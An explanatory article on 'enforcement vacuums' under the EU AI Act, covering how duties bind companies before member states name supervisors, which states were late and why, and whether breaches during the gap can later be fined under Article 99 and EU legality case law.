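# Enforcement vacuums: AI duties that apply before their regulators are in place

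## How the EU AI Act divides duties, supervisors and starting dates

Since 2 August 2026, a company that sells a customer-service chatbot in the European Union has had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. If the company ignores the rule, a customer who lives in a country that has not named an AI supervisor has no national authority to complain to.

That customer is in an enforcement vacuum, a period in which a legal duty binds someone but no public body can enforce it, in law or in practice. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council (the national governments' ministers) adopted in 2024, has produced several such periods. Some result from the dates the legislators set in the Act. Others arose because most member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisors. The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps a public list of national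 contact points for the Act. In March 2026 the list had entries for eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

### Direct duties, national enforcement

EU laws that set rules for companies are mostly directives or regulations. A directive sets out a result, and each member state must then write it into national law ("transpose" it), so a company usually has no duties under it until its own parliament has acted. A regulation binds people and companies directly in every member state from the date in its text. The AI Act is a regulation, so a German chatbot maker's duties under it apply whether or not the German parliament has passed a law. The Act's last article, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, ends with the standard wording that the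 Act is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States".

Enforcement, however, has to wait for member states to act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists two jobs for them under the date of 2 August 2025: designating national authorities and adopting national laws on penalties. Both usually take national legislation, or at least a government decision. The Act's duties on companies apply directly because it is a regulation, but much of its enforcement works more like a directive, which depends on national measures. A company can therefore be fully bound by a duty before its government has done either job.

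### Who supervises what

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. When a furniture shop puts an assistant on its website, the assistant that customers use is a system, and the language model inside it, perhaps from OpenAI, Google or Mistral, is a general-purpose model.

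The Act also divides duties between providers and deployers. A "provider" develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and brings it to market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. If the shop buys its chatbot ready-made, three companies are involved in each conversation: the provider of the model, the provider of the chatbot, and the shop as deployer.

The duties for AI systems rise with the risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. It also sets transparency requirements, including the chatbot rule, for systems that might mislead people. Most other systems face few duties or none. For AI models, every provider has a basic set of duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk", the legal category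 that includes frontier models, have extra ones. A model enters that category if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must then also evaluate the model and assess its risks.

National authorities supervise most systems. The Commission alone supervises the models, through its AI Office (the Act's definitions make the two names legally interchangeable). Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has also been the sole supervisor of certain systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those that form part of very large online platforms. The opening example therefore needs a chatbot from a company that builds on somebody else's model. A complaint about a model maker's own chatbot would normally go to the AI Office, which has opened forms for such complaints. Complaints about other AI systems go to national authorities through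 whatever mechanism each country has set up, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

Each state needs at least two kinds of national competent authority, though one body may do both jobs:

- A market surveillance authority checks systems that are already on the market. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* gives its powers as access to documentation, data sets and source code, remote monitoring, requests for corrective measures, and penalties.
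- A notifying authority works one step removed, and before sale. It approves and monitors the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems. Once approved, such an organisation becomes a "notified body".

A state may split market surveillance among several authorities, and the Act provides for separate ones in some fields, such as banking and policing. One of them must then serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and the other states. A vacuum can therefore be partial, with a working supervisor for AI in banks but none for AI in a furniture shop.

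The effects also differ depending on which kind of authority is missing. A company that breaks the rules has little to fear from the state if there is no market surveillance authority. Without notifying authorities there are no notified bodies, so a company that wants to comply may be unable to get the certificate it needs. Once the high-risk rules apply, a maker of facial recognition systems could face this problem, or at least have to look for a notified body abroad.

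Under Article 85, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. This right presupposes that such an authority exists. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

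### The calendar

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to start in stages up to August 2027. The AI Omnibus, an amending law numbered Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed several of the later dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes how the legislators split the Omnibus off from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before those rules applied.

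The left-hand dates in the table below come from the amended Act. The right-hand dates are based on when the Act's enforcement provisions start to apply and on the Commission's timeline.

| Rule | Duty applies | Someone can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (original list) | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| States must name authorities and adopt penalty rules | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 (the Commission, against the state) |
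| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 (the Commission only) |
| Transparency duties, including the chatbot rule | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, if the supervisor exists |
| Watermarking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026, if the supervisor exists |
| New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026, if the supervisor exists |
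| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III (hiring, education, policing and others) | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027, if the supervisor exists |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028, if the supervisor exists |

Some rows of the table do not show that older products are treated differently. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The watermarking date reflects a four-month grace period for older systems, while generative systems released on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from the start. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on sale when its rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.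 For many products, the lack of a supervisor will therefore matter later than the table shows, because the duty starts later.

### Gaps by design and gaps by delay

Wherever the right-hand date is later than the left-hand one, the legislators planned a gap. There are two of these.

The original prohibitions applied for eighteen months before enforcement began. The Act's chapters start on different days, and the chapter with the surveillance powers and the right to complain started only on 2 August 2026. The legal position was unclear from August 2025, when the penalties chapter began to apply. A state that acted promptly could then have had an authority and a scale of fines in place for a ban that was already binding, but the Act's own powers to investigate breaches did not yet apply. Perhaps such a state could have acted under its national law, but the Commission's timeline puts the start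 of enforcement for the prohibitions at August 2026. The gap was deliberate. Recital 179 of the Act's preamble acknowledges that the prohibitions would have their full effect only once governance and enforcement were in place, and justifies the early date by the seriousness of the risks and by the effect the bans could have elsewhere, for example in civil cases.

Providers of general-purpose models had to meet their duties from August 2025, but the legislators delayed the Commission's powers to investigate and fine them until August 2026. No other authority supervises these models under the Act, so for twelve months no public body could use the Act to enforce those duties.

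The other sort of gap arises when a state is late in setting up its authorities. The table gives no end date for it because it lasts until the state acts. Under the original calendar, national authorities were to exist by August 2025 and start enforcing in August 2026. During that year, a missing authority mostly meant lost preparation time, because its main powers under the Act had not begun. Since 2 August 2026, a missing authority has left duties that already apply without a supervisor. One sort of gap can also follow directly from the other. In a country that still had no market surveillance authority that August, the planned gap in enforcing the ban on social scoring became an unplanned one, and a company there would have noticed no difference.

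Nobody breaks the law by failing to enforce during a planned gap, but an unplanned gap puts the member state in breach of EU law. The Commission can then open an infringement procedure, the route by which it takes a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. Lawmakers can also shrink a vacuum without appointing anyone, by postponing the duty. The AI Omnibus did this for high-risk systems, partly because so many national authorities did not yet exist.

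### Unnamed, unempowered, unresourced

A vacuum takes one of three forms, depending on how far the state (or the EU) has got.

An authority is *unnamed* when a country has not chosen a body for the role. In June 2026, for example, Austria had appointed neither a market surveillance authority nor a notifying authority, according to a country-by-country table by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). It had only set up an AI Service Desk under its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, to support the Act's implementation and take companies' questions.

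An authority is *unempowered* when it exists and is known but lacks the legal powers to act. By design, the AI Office was in this position towards model providers from August 2025 to August 2026. Among the member states, unnamed and unempowered authorities can be hard to tell apart. In the Commission's April 2026 contact list, an asterisk beside Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain meant that the national decision to designate the listed body still awaited final adoption. Spain's designation was unfinished even though the listed body was an agency created specifically to supervise AI.

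An authority is *unresourced* when it has the powers but too few staff or too little money to use them. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 national-level responsibilities in the original text, 55 of them categories of enforcement activity, from registering notifications about police use of facial recognition to vetting would-be notified bodies. A lack of resources is the hardest form of enforcement vacuum to see from outside, because the Commission's list has a blank where an authority is missing but doesn't show how many staff an existing one has.

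### What Article 70 requires

The relevant standard is *Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act. The sentence that requires states to designate their authorities contains no deadline. The 2 August 2025 deadline comes from the Act's final article, which makes the whole governance chapter apply from that day, and from a clause in Article 70 requiring states to publish contact details by then.

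National authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must not do anything incompatible with their duties. An authority can still be part of the government: in April 2026 Ireland's single point of contact, which must by law be a market surveillance authority, was the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment.

States must also give the authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and the infrastructure to do the work. Each authority needs enough staff "permanently available", which seems to rule out relying on consultants hired for each case. The staff's combined expertise must cover AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Few existing regulators are likely to have all this expertise in house. For example,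 a telecoms regulator will probably have too few people who know fundamental rights law, and a data protection authority too few product safety engineers.

Article 70 sets no minimum budget or headcount, so the state that funds the authorities first judges what counts as "adequate" and "sufficient". Each state reviews its authorities' needs every year. It also had to report to the Commission on their money and staff by 2 August 2025, including its own assessment of whether these were adequate. It must report again every two years, so the next report is due in August 2027. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative per member state, for discussion and "possible recommendations".

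## Which national supervisors were missing, and why

Article 70 sets a deadline, but a government has to choose a body, pass a law or decree, give the body powers, set penalties and hire staff before a supervisor can act on a complaint. The body then has to open its first case. The order of these steps varies. Spain set up its AI agency in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and in June 2026 still had only a draft of the accompanying law.

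On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu, listed six countries as having neither a market surveillance authority nor a notifying authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Belgium's coalition agreement points to the postal and telecoms regulator, and an Austrian government plan of 2023 indicated that the country's AI Service Desk would eventually take on market surveillance. Neither body could take complaints as the AI authority until it was appointed. On 30 July, three days before the transparency duties began, Austria still had no authority and no bill to create one, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the opposition Greens. The Greens have an incentive to criticise the government, but the missing authority matches the June listing.

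More countries had chosen a body but not yet passed the law. In June the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Spain had bills or drafts that named authorities. Luxembourg's dated from December 2024. Romania had a government memorandum, and Portugal had an announcement by a secretary of state.

Countries usually choose a supervisor and set its powers and penalties in the same law, so few have done the first without the second, although Denmark may have. Hiring comes later, and even a state that met its deadlines could not have used the Act's surveillance powers to open a first case before August 2026.

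### Why the counts disagree

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) gives the most detailed count from before the deadline, based on a search of official websites, the press and legal blogs up to 23 July 2025. Ten days before the deadline, 13 of the 27 states had not announced their authorities. The other 14 had some public plan, though two of the plans were not government policy. A minor party had written Bulgaria's, and Germany's was an unofficial draft from before an election. Across all 27 states, 21 had not sent a bill to parliament, and only Denmark and Lithuania designated authorities by law in time.

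Later counts measure other things. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, September 2025), a law firm's blog post, counted the single points of contact on the European Commission's list. The Future of Life Institute counts a state as "clear" if it has designated both kinds of authority. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a database of the bodies and governance models in the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

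| Date | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | 14 of 27 | States with a publicly known plan | Pinto |
| 2 August 2025 | 2 of 27 | States that had designated authorities by law | Pinto |
| September 2025 | 7 of 27 | Contact points on the Commission's list | Technology's Legal Edge |
| April 2026 | 8 of 27 | The same list, with three entries awaiting final adoption | European Commission |
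| 17 June 2026 | 9 clear, 12 partly clear, 6 unclear | States with both kinds of authority; with a bill, an announcement or one authority; with none | Future of Life Institute |
| 1 September 2026 | 28 of 30 | Countries with an identifiable governance model, including three outside the EU | Cabas Arráiz |

Only five countries appear in both April's group of eight and June's group of nine: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta counted as clear in June, but the Commission's April list was blank for all four, even though Finland's law had been in force since 1 January. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain had entries on the list but had not completed the process at national level. The list records what governments have told the Commission, which can lag behind national law or run ahead of it.

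Cabas Arráiz's database seems to map who does the enforcement work or is expected to, rather than count legally complete designations. It includes 72 bodies, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, and gives Austria a "centralised" model built around its AI Service Desk. If the Greens are right, Austria had still appointed nobody in August. The jump to 28 in September therefore does not mean that enforcement had become almost complete.

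The law firm CMS gives a much larger figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* and concludes that the member states complied with their duty to notify. Its count includes every authority that already polices the safety of products such as toys, lifts and machinery, among them the Greek recycling agency. These bodies can't help someone with a complaint about a shop's chatbot. Many of them will be responsible for AI inside the products they already check, but the Act's high-risk rules for those products don't start until August 2028.

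The best figure for late summer 2026 is probably ten of the 27 EU states, counting the nine rated "clear" in June and Germany, whose law took effect in July. This assumes that no other state finished after June, which is uncertain for Poland in particular, and that Denmark's "clear" rating is correct.

### Germany: a year late, four days early

Germany had a draft well before the deadline. The Universität des Saarlandes records a press report of 13 January 2025 on a ministerial draft that divided supervision among several authorities and estimated how many new staff would be needed at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy, post and railways. An early federal election then interrupted the work. The new government's digital ministry (BMDS) published its own draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), in September, the month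 after the deadline.

The cabinet did not adopt a bill until 10 February 2026. It sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, three days later as especially urgent, and to the Bundestag, the elected chamber, on 9 March. In the bill's explanatory section, the government stated that member states had to finish this legislation by 2 August 2025 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). That deadline had passed seven months before the bill reached the Bundestag.

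According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 28 July. It took effect the next day, almost a year after the deadline and four days before the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026) reports that an attempt to send the bill to the two chambers' mediation committee failed. If it had succeeded, Germany would quite likely have missed the August date too.

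Parliament accounts for less than half of this delay. Thirteen months passed between the January 2025 draft and cabinet approval, and the bill then took about five and a half months to enter into force.

The Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority unless the law names another. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI tied to regulated financial business. Existing product regulators remain responsible for their products, and the Federal Office for Information Security approves testing bodies for high-risk systems. A new chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, which is not subject to instructions, supervises high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on the day the law took effect that it would receive complaints about breaches of the Act and pass them to another authority where necessary. This gives customers in Germany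 one place to complain.

The authorities can inspect premises and, where appropriate, get remote access to AI systems. The law also adds fines of up to €50,000 for lesser offences that the Act's own fining rules do not cover. So Germany has authorities with names and powers, but some holes remain:

- Each of the 16 states supervises its own public bodies' use of AI, in schools and police forces for example, through whatever authority state law makes competent. The federal law does not create those authorities, although states may hand the task to the Bundesnetzagentur.
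- Nobody can fine a public body. Simmons & Simmons point out that the Act arguably lets states decide only how heavily to fine public bodies, not whether to fine them at all.
- Under the government's bill, the Bundesnetzagentur could act against a federal tax authority only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two could not agree in time, the case would pass to the ministry, which is in charge of the federal tax administration.
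- The law has no binding procedure for settling disagreements between authorities about what the Act means.

State officials may have doubted how quickly the product regulators could take on AI. A Bundesrat committee paper proposed that the Bundesnetzagentur take over market surveillance for the law's first twelve months, replacing a clause that made the existing product regulators responsible for AI in regulated products. The agency says that those regulators are in charge of their sectors under the final arrangement.

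### Denmark: named by law, unsettled in practice

Denmark appeared to be a model of compliance. Its Law No. 467 took effect on 2 August 2025, the day of the deadline. The law made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, and named the data protection authority and the court administration as further market surveillance authorities. Pinto counted Denmark as one of the two states that were on time, and the Future of Life Institute rated it "clear".

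A year later, however, the Danish digital ministry said that Denmark had not settled which authorities would supervise the transparency rules and was still working on designating supervisors. Its written answer was published in the newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had introduced a bill to create the framework for Danish supervision, but it lapsed because of the March 2026 election. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year, which starts in October.

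Both accounts can be right if Denmark legislated in stages, which is the most likely explanation, although neither the tracker nor the ministry's answer lists the duties that the 2025 law covers. When that law took effect, the prohibitions were the main rules already in force for AI systems, and a law that named authorities for those would have met the deadline. The bill that lapsed would then have assigned supervision of the duties starting in August 2026, including the chatbot and deepfake rules. If so, the Agency for Digital Government has been named and has some powers, but none over a chatbot that passes itself off as a person. That would make Denmark *unempowered* for the transparency duties rather than unnamed. This is an inference from the dates and the ministry's answer.

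If that is what happened, a tracker that records whether a state has named its authorities will miss the gap, and other "clear" states could have similar gaps. It would be better to check which body is authorised to act on each duty.

Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, objected that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The missing supervisor also leaves companies without official advice on what the rules require. Andreas Holbak Espersen, digital director of the employers' federation Dansk Industri, noted that companies cannot postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year and said they should be able to expect an authority that can guide them.

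### France, Spain, the Netherlands, Poland and Ireland

These five were at quite different points when the Future of Life Institute updated its tracker on 17 June 2026.

**France** had a legislative proposal that named the consumer protection and competition directorate as coordinator and contact point. Pinto counts 17 market surveillance authorities in the plan, often with shared mandates, and 15 areas of AI use for the data protection authority alone.

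**Spain** had an agency and a draft law. According to CMS, the draft makes the agency responsible for most of the prohibitions, the transparency duties and several high-risk fields, including hiring and education. The same law is to name the notifying authority.

**The Netherlands** did not publish draft legislation until April 2026. The draft would make ten sector regulators both market surveillance and notifying authorities. The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate them, and the inspectorate would serve as the contact point.

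**Poland** chose to create a new body, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The lower house passed the law on 11 June 2026, and the upper house still had to approve it.

**Ireland** had finished its designations in 2025 by statutory instrument, a form of legislation that ministers make themselves. It named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. Their new tasks include supervising high-risk AI in finance and in parts of law enforcement, according to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*. A National AI Office was due by 2 August 2026 to coordinate these bodies and replace the minister as contact point.

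### What held the states up

Pinto attributes the missed deadline to difficulty in dividing powers among authorities, slow legislation, and national politics such as elections. It also seems plausible that decentralised designs took longer to arrange and that governments were waiting for the AI Omnibus. The evidence for these five explanations is very uneven.

Elections are the best-supported explanation for the missing supervisors. The Danish ministry said it lost its bill because of an election. In Germany, the election explains why the January 2025 draft did not advance that spring, but not why the new government took until February 2026 to adopt a bill.

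Slow legislation is easy to document, most clearly in Luxembourg, where a bill is still pending after eighteen months. But it doesn't explain much, because a bill can stall in parliament over a crowded timetable, a real dispute or indifference, and the dates alone don't show which.

Disputes over which authority gets the job probably caused more delay than anyone can prove, because ministries argue in private. For France, Pinto relies on a press report that arbitration between authorities lasted months. In Austria, the Greens blame a year of quarrels over jurisdiction. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that its members do much of the work. Of the 14 national plans that Pinto compared, nine made the data protection authority a market surveillance authority, while the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania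 and Poland left theirs out. The German data protection authorities called their exclusion a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". This proves there was a conflict over roles, but not how much delay it caused.

There is little evidence that decentralised designs caused delay, although more bodies mean more ministries to consult. Ireland designated 15 market surveillance authorities and Finland also spread the work among existing agencies, and both were "clear" by June 2026. Austria and Belgium each had one obvious candidate for the main role but had appointed nobody. Cyprus and Lithuania, with a single market surveillance authority each, were early, so simplicity may help. The type of legal act may matter as much. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary a government decree, neither of which has to go through the full parliamentary process for a bill.

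Waiting for the AI Omnibus is the weakest explanation for the original delay. In September 2025, a month after the deadline, the Commission's simplification package was not expected until December, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Talk of simplification may have made governments less anxious earlier in the year, and a pending postponement of the high-risk rules could well have lowered the priority of national bills in 2026. But Pinto does not list waiting for the Omnibus among the causes, and the Danish ministry did not mention it. Waiting would also have made little legal sense, because the chatbot and deepfake duties still applied from August 2026 and needed supervisors.

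States may also often be late with this sort of task. By 2 November 2024 they had to list the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, which would get extra access to documents on high-risk AI. Governments only had to identify bodies that already existed, yet Italy had still not done so in August 2025. All 27 lists were complete by June 2026, when only nine states had both of the authorities that Article 70 requires. Governments evidently found it much easier to list existing bodies than to assign new powers and budgets.

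### Staff and money

A government that had not chosen an authority had little to say about funding and staff in its first report to the Commission, and Article 70 does not require anyone to publish these reports. Draft national laws are a better public source, and Germany's is unusually detailed.

The German government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 full-time posts, 33.2 for specialist work and 9.8 for support. Staff, materials and overheads would cost about €6.2 million a year. The agency would also spend €6.3 million a year on IT, a testing environment for companies and a link to the EU's database, after €3 million in one-off costs. Among other federal bodies, the information security office would need 13 posts, the agency that develops technology for the security services would need eight, and the occupational safety institute would need five.

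These are a bill's estimates of need, so they do not show how many people have started work. They also predate the Omnibus, so the Bundesnetzagentur may need fewer specialists in its first year than the government calculated. But 33 specialists must cover prohibited practices, transparency and several high-risk fields for the EU's largest economy, and also coordinate the other German authorities.

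The German federal government put the total yearly cost to public administration at €49 million, of which €33 million falls on the states and municipalities and the rest on the federal government itself. It left the details of funding and posts for federal bodies other than the Bundesnetzagentur to budget negotiations in the coming years.

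## Whether conduct during the gap can be punished later

The chatbot maker from the opening example may have been breaking the disclosure rule for months by the time a late state appoints its supervisor. The supervisor can probably still fine the company for those months if the state had already put its penalties into law, but probably not if the penalties were missing too.

### What a fine requires

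An authority can fine a company under the AI Act only if a duty already applies, the law sets a penalty for breaking it, and the authority has the power to impose that penalty.

The duty comes directly from EU law because the Act is a regulation. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Belgisch Interventie- en Restitutiebureau v SGS Belgium NV and Others* (2010) that some provisions of a regulation, including the penalties in that case, need further measures before they can take effect.

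The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) describes the Act's prohibitions as "directly applicable as from 2 February 2025", when no authority could yet fine anyone under the Act. Duties still apply without a penalty, so a company that hides that its chatbot is a machine acts unlawfully from the day its duty to disclose this applies. That can matter even without a fine, for example if somebody takes the company to court.

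The penalty depends partly on national law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the old and new wording of Article 99, under which each state must set rules on penalties and notify the Commission of them. The Act sets maximum fines but no minimum. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for a breach of the transparency duties and many others. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. For breaching a transparency duty, a chatbot start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000, while a large company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million.

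The power to impose the fine depends almost entirely on national law. Article 99 lets a state leave fines to its courts if its legal system works that way. Such a state already has a body that can impose the fine, but it still needs someone to investigate and bring the case.

None of this protects a company whose chatbot runs on its own model, because the AI Office can fine that company directly, without waiting for any national law.

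### No penalty without an earlier law

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights both bar courts from convicting people of something that was not an offence when they did it, or giving them a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time. Article 49 adds that if the law later provides for a lighter penalty, the lighter one applies. National authorities must respect the Charter whenever they implement EU law, which includes fining companies under the AI Act.

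Both articles are about criminal offences, whereas the AI Act calls its fines administrative. But a penalty labelled administrative can still be criminal for the purposes of the Charter, depending on the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The principle of lex posterior mitius extends to a penalty* (2025). The case concerned the driver of a Slovak concrete lorry, who was fined €200 in 2015 because the lorry's tachograph, which records driving times, had missed its inspection. Slovak law treated the offence as administrative. EU law later changed so that states could exempt such lorries, and Slovakia did so while the driver's appeal was pending.

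The European Court of Justice left the Slovak court to apply those tests but indicated that the €200 fine probably met them, according to eucrim's *ECJ clarifies principle lex posterior mitius*, an analysis by a Max Planck Institute researcher. If so, it would be hard to argue that a fine of up to €15 million falls outside the Charter. The preamble to the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also recognises that states may lay down penalties "of a criminal nature" under Article 99.

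If a supervisor persuaded a court that its fine was not criminal, the company would lose its right under EU law to benefit from a later, lighter rule. But the judges in *SGS Belgium* held that even a non-criminal penalty needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis".

### Beef for Egypt and watches for Poland

*SGS Belgium* is the main ruling on what counts as such a basis. In June 1997 the Belgian company Firme Derwa shipped 741 tonnes of beef to Egypt and claimed an EU export refund of about €1.4 million. To keep the money, it had to prove that the beef had entered the country. The inspection firm SGS Belgium certified that Egyptian customs had cleared it. Investigators later found that SGS Egypt had faxed SGS Belgium six weeks before the date of the certificate to say that the beef could not enter because Egypt had banned Belgian beef. The Belgian refund agency demanded €4.5 million from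 SGS Belgium, including a penalty of twice the refund.

The agency relied partly on a 1995 EU regulation that protects the EU budget. Under that regulation, irregularities "may" lead to various administrative penalties, which authorities "may" also apply to people who took part in the irregularity. The Belgian government and the Commission argued that these provisions applied directly. The Austrian government, SGS Belgium and the exporter disagreed, and the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with them because the regulation did not specify which penalty should follow from an irregularity or which operators should face it. An authority could punish SGS Belgium only if EU rules for the sector, or the law of the member state, had provided for a penalty on that category of firm before the irregularity took place.

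The second half of the ruling is more favourable to authorities. EU law did not require states to have sanctions for inspection firms that issued false certificates until 2002, but the judges held that states were free to introduce them earlier. A 1985 Belgian decree made such firms jointly liable for the financial consequences of their certificates, and the judges accepted that this might be enough if the Belgian court found it clear. However, they limited the penalty the agency could impose. The double penalty was for exporters who had intentionally given false information, so if the exporter knew nothing of the false certificate, the agency could impose on SGS Belgium only the lighter penalty of half the amount overclaimed.

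The judges were ruling on the EU budget, which has its own rule that the law must provide for a penalty before the irregularity occurs. Applying the ruling to AI is therefore an analogy, though probably a good one, because the judges linked that rule to the general principle of legality.

An older case is closer to the AI Act in structure because it involved an EU regulation that banned something and required states to introduce the penalties. In 2000, Austrian customs officers found 19 fake watches, apparently on their way from Italy to Poland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Le droit communautaire relatif aux produits de contrefaçon est applicable aux marchandises* (2004). The regulation covered fakes in transit, but it was uncertain whether Austrian trade mark law did. In the judgment, *Criminal proceedings against X* (2004), the judges held that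 a court may not impose a criminal penalty for conduct that national law does not prohibit, even if national law is contrary to EU law.

*Sic Transit Gloria* (2004), a post on the intellectual property law blog The IPKat, explains why it made no difference that the ban was in a directly effective regulation. The states still had to put the penalties into national law, so the judges applied the reasoning they use for directives. Somebody who only moved fake watches through Austria could therefore escape criminal punishment if the state had failed to legislate, and a chatbot maker may escape a fine in the same way.

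### Whether Article 99 is enough by itself

The best argument available to a supervisor appointed late is that Article 99 is far more specific than the provisions in *SGS Belgium*. It names the duties, provides that breaches "shall be subject to administrative fines", and sets the ceilings and the factors that determine the amount. The Act has been public since July 2024, two years before the chatbot rule began to apply, so a company could have foreseen a fine. Letting people foresee the consequences of their conduct is one purpose of the legality principle.

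Another argument comes from the AI Omnibus, under which the AI Office applies the ceilings and factors in Article 99 when it fines a company, without any national penalty law. The legislators evidently thought those paragraphs were complete enough for an authority to use.

But a separate article gives the AI Office the power to impose fines, and the Act has no equivalent for national authorities. Instead, Article 99 begins by requiring states to lay down the rules on penalties. The Omnibus reworded that sentence to list "administrative fines" among the measures states must lay down, which makes it harder to argue that the fines exist before a state has acted. States also have choices to make, because the ceiling allows anything from a warning to a €15 million fine.

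These objections seem stronger than the supervisor's case, mainly because the watch case also involved a clear EU ban and an instruction to states to provide the penalties. But that case was about criminal penalties in the ordinary sense, and the regulation at issue did not fix the amount of any fine, so some doubt will remain until a court rules on Article 99 itself.

### One chatbot, three outcomes

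Suppose a company builds a chatbot on someone else's model and, from 2 August 2026, doesn't tell users they are talking to a machine. The state has no supervisor and no penalties for breaches of the Act until a law creating both takes effect on 1 March 2027.

If the company adds the notice on 31 January 2027, it will probably avoid a fine, because the new national law cannot apply retroactively to conduct that ended a month earlier. The supervisor would have to rely on Article 99 alone, with the weaknesses described above.

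Now suppose the company waits until 31 March. The breach has then lasted 242 days, 31 of them under the new law. The supervisor can fine the company for those 31 days, because the duty, the penalty and the supervisor were all in place. It is arguable whether the supervisor can also fine it for the first 211 days. Article 99 lists the "duration of the infringement" among the factors that determine a fine, and the infringement did last 242 days. But a higher fine for the earlier days would punish the company for conduct that carried no penalty at the time, which the legality principle forbids.

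The earlier months could still matter as evidence. Under Article 99, supervisors also consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and a company that had ignored the rule since August would find it hard to claim an innocent mistake in March. A careful supervisor would probably use the early period in this way and state in its decision that the fine covers only the days since 1 March.

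It could also order the company to add the notice. An order to comply from now on does not punish past conduct, so the date of the penalty law should not matter.

If the state instead had its penalties in force by 2 August 2026 and lacked only a supervisor until 1 March, the company that stopped in January could face a fine. The test in *SGS Belgium* is whether the law provided for a penalty on that category of operator before the breach, and this state's law did. The company knew what penalty it risked, even if it had reason to think that nobody was checking compliance.

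If the national law provides that "the supervisor may impose a fine" but leaves the choice of supervisor to a later decree, the company might still argue that the penalty was incomplete until the decree was issued. This argument seems weak, but a national court would have to decide it. The supervisor would also need proof of what the chatbot displayed months earlier, when no authority could order the company to keep records.

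| Situation | Can the supervisor fine conduct before 1 March 2027? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
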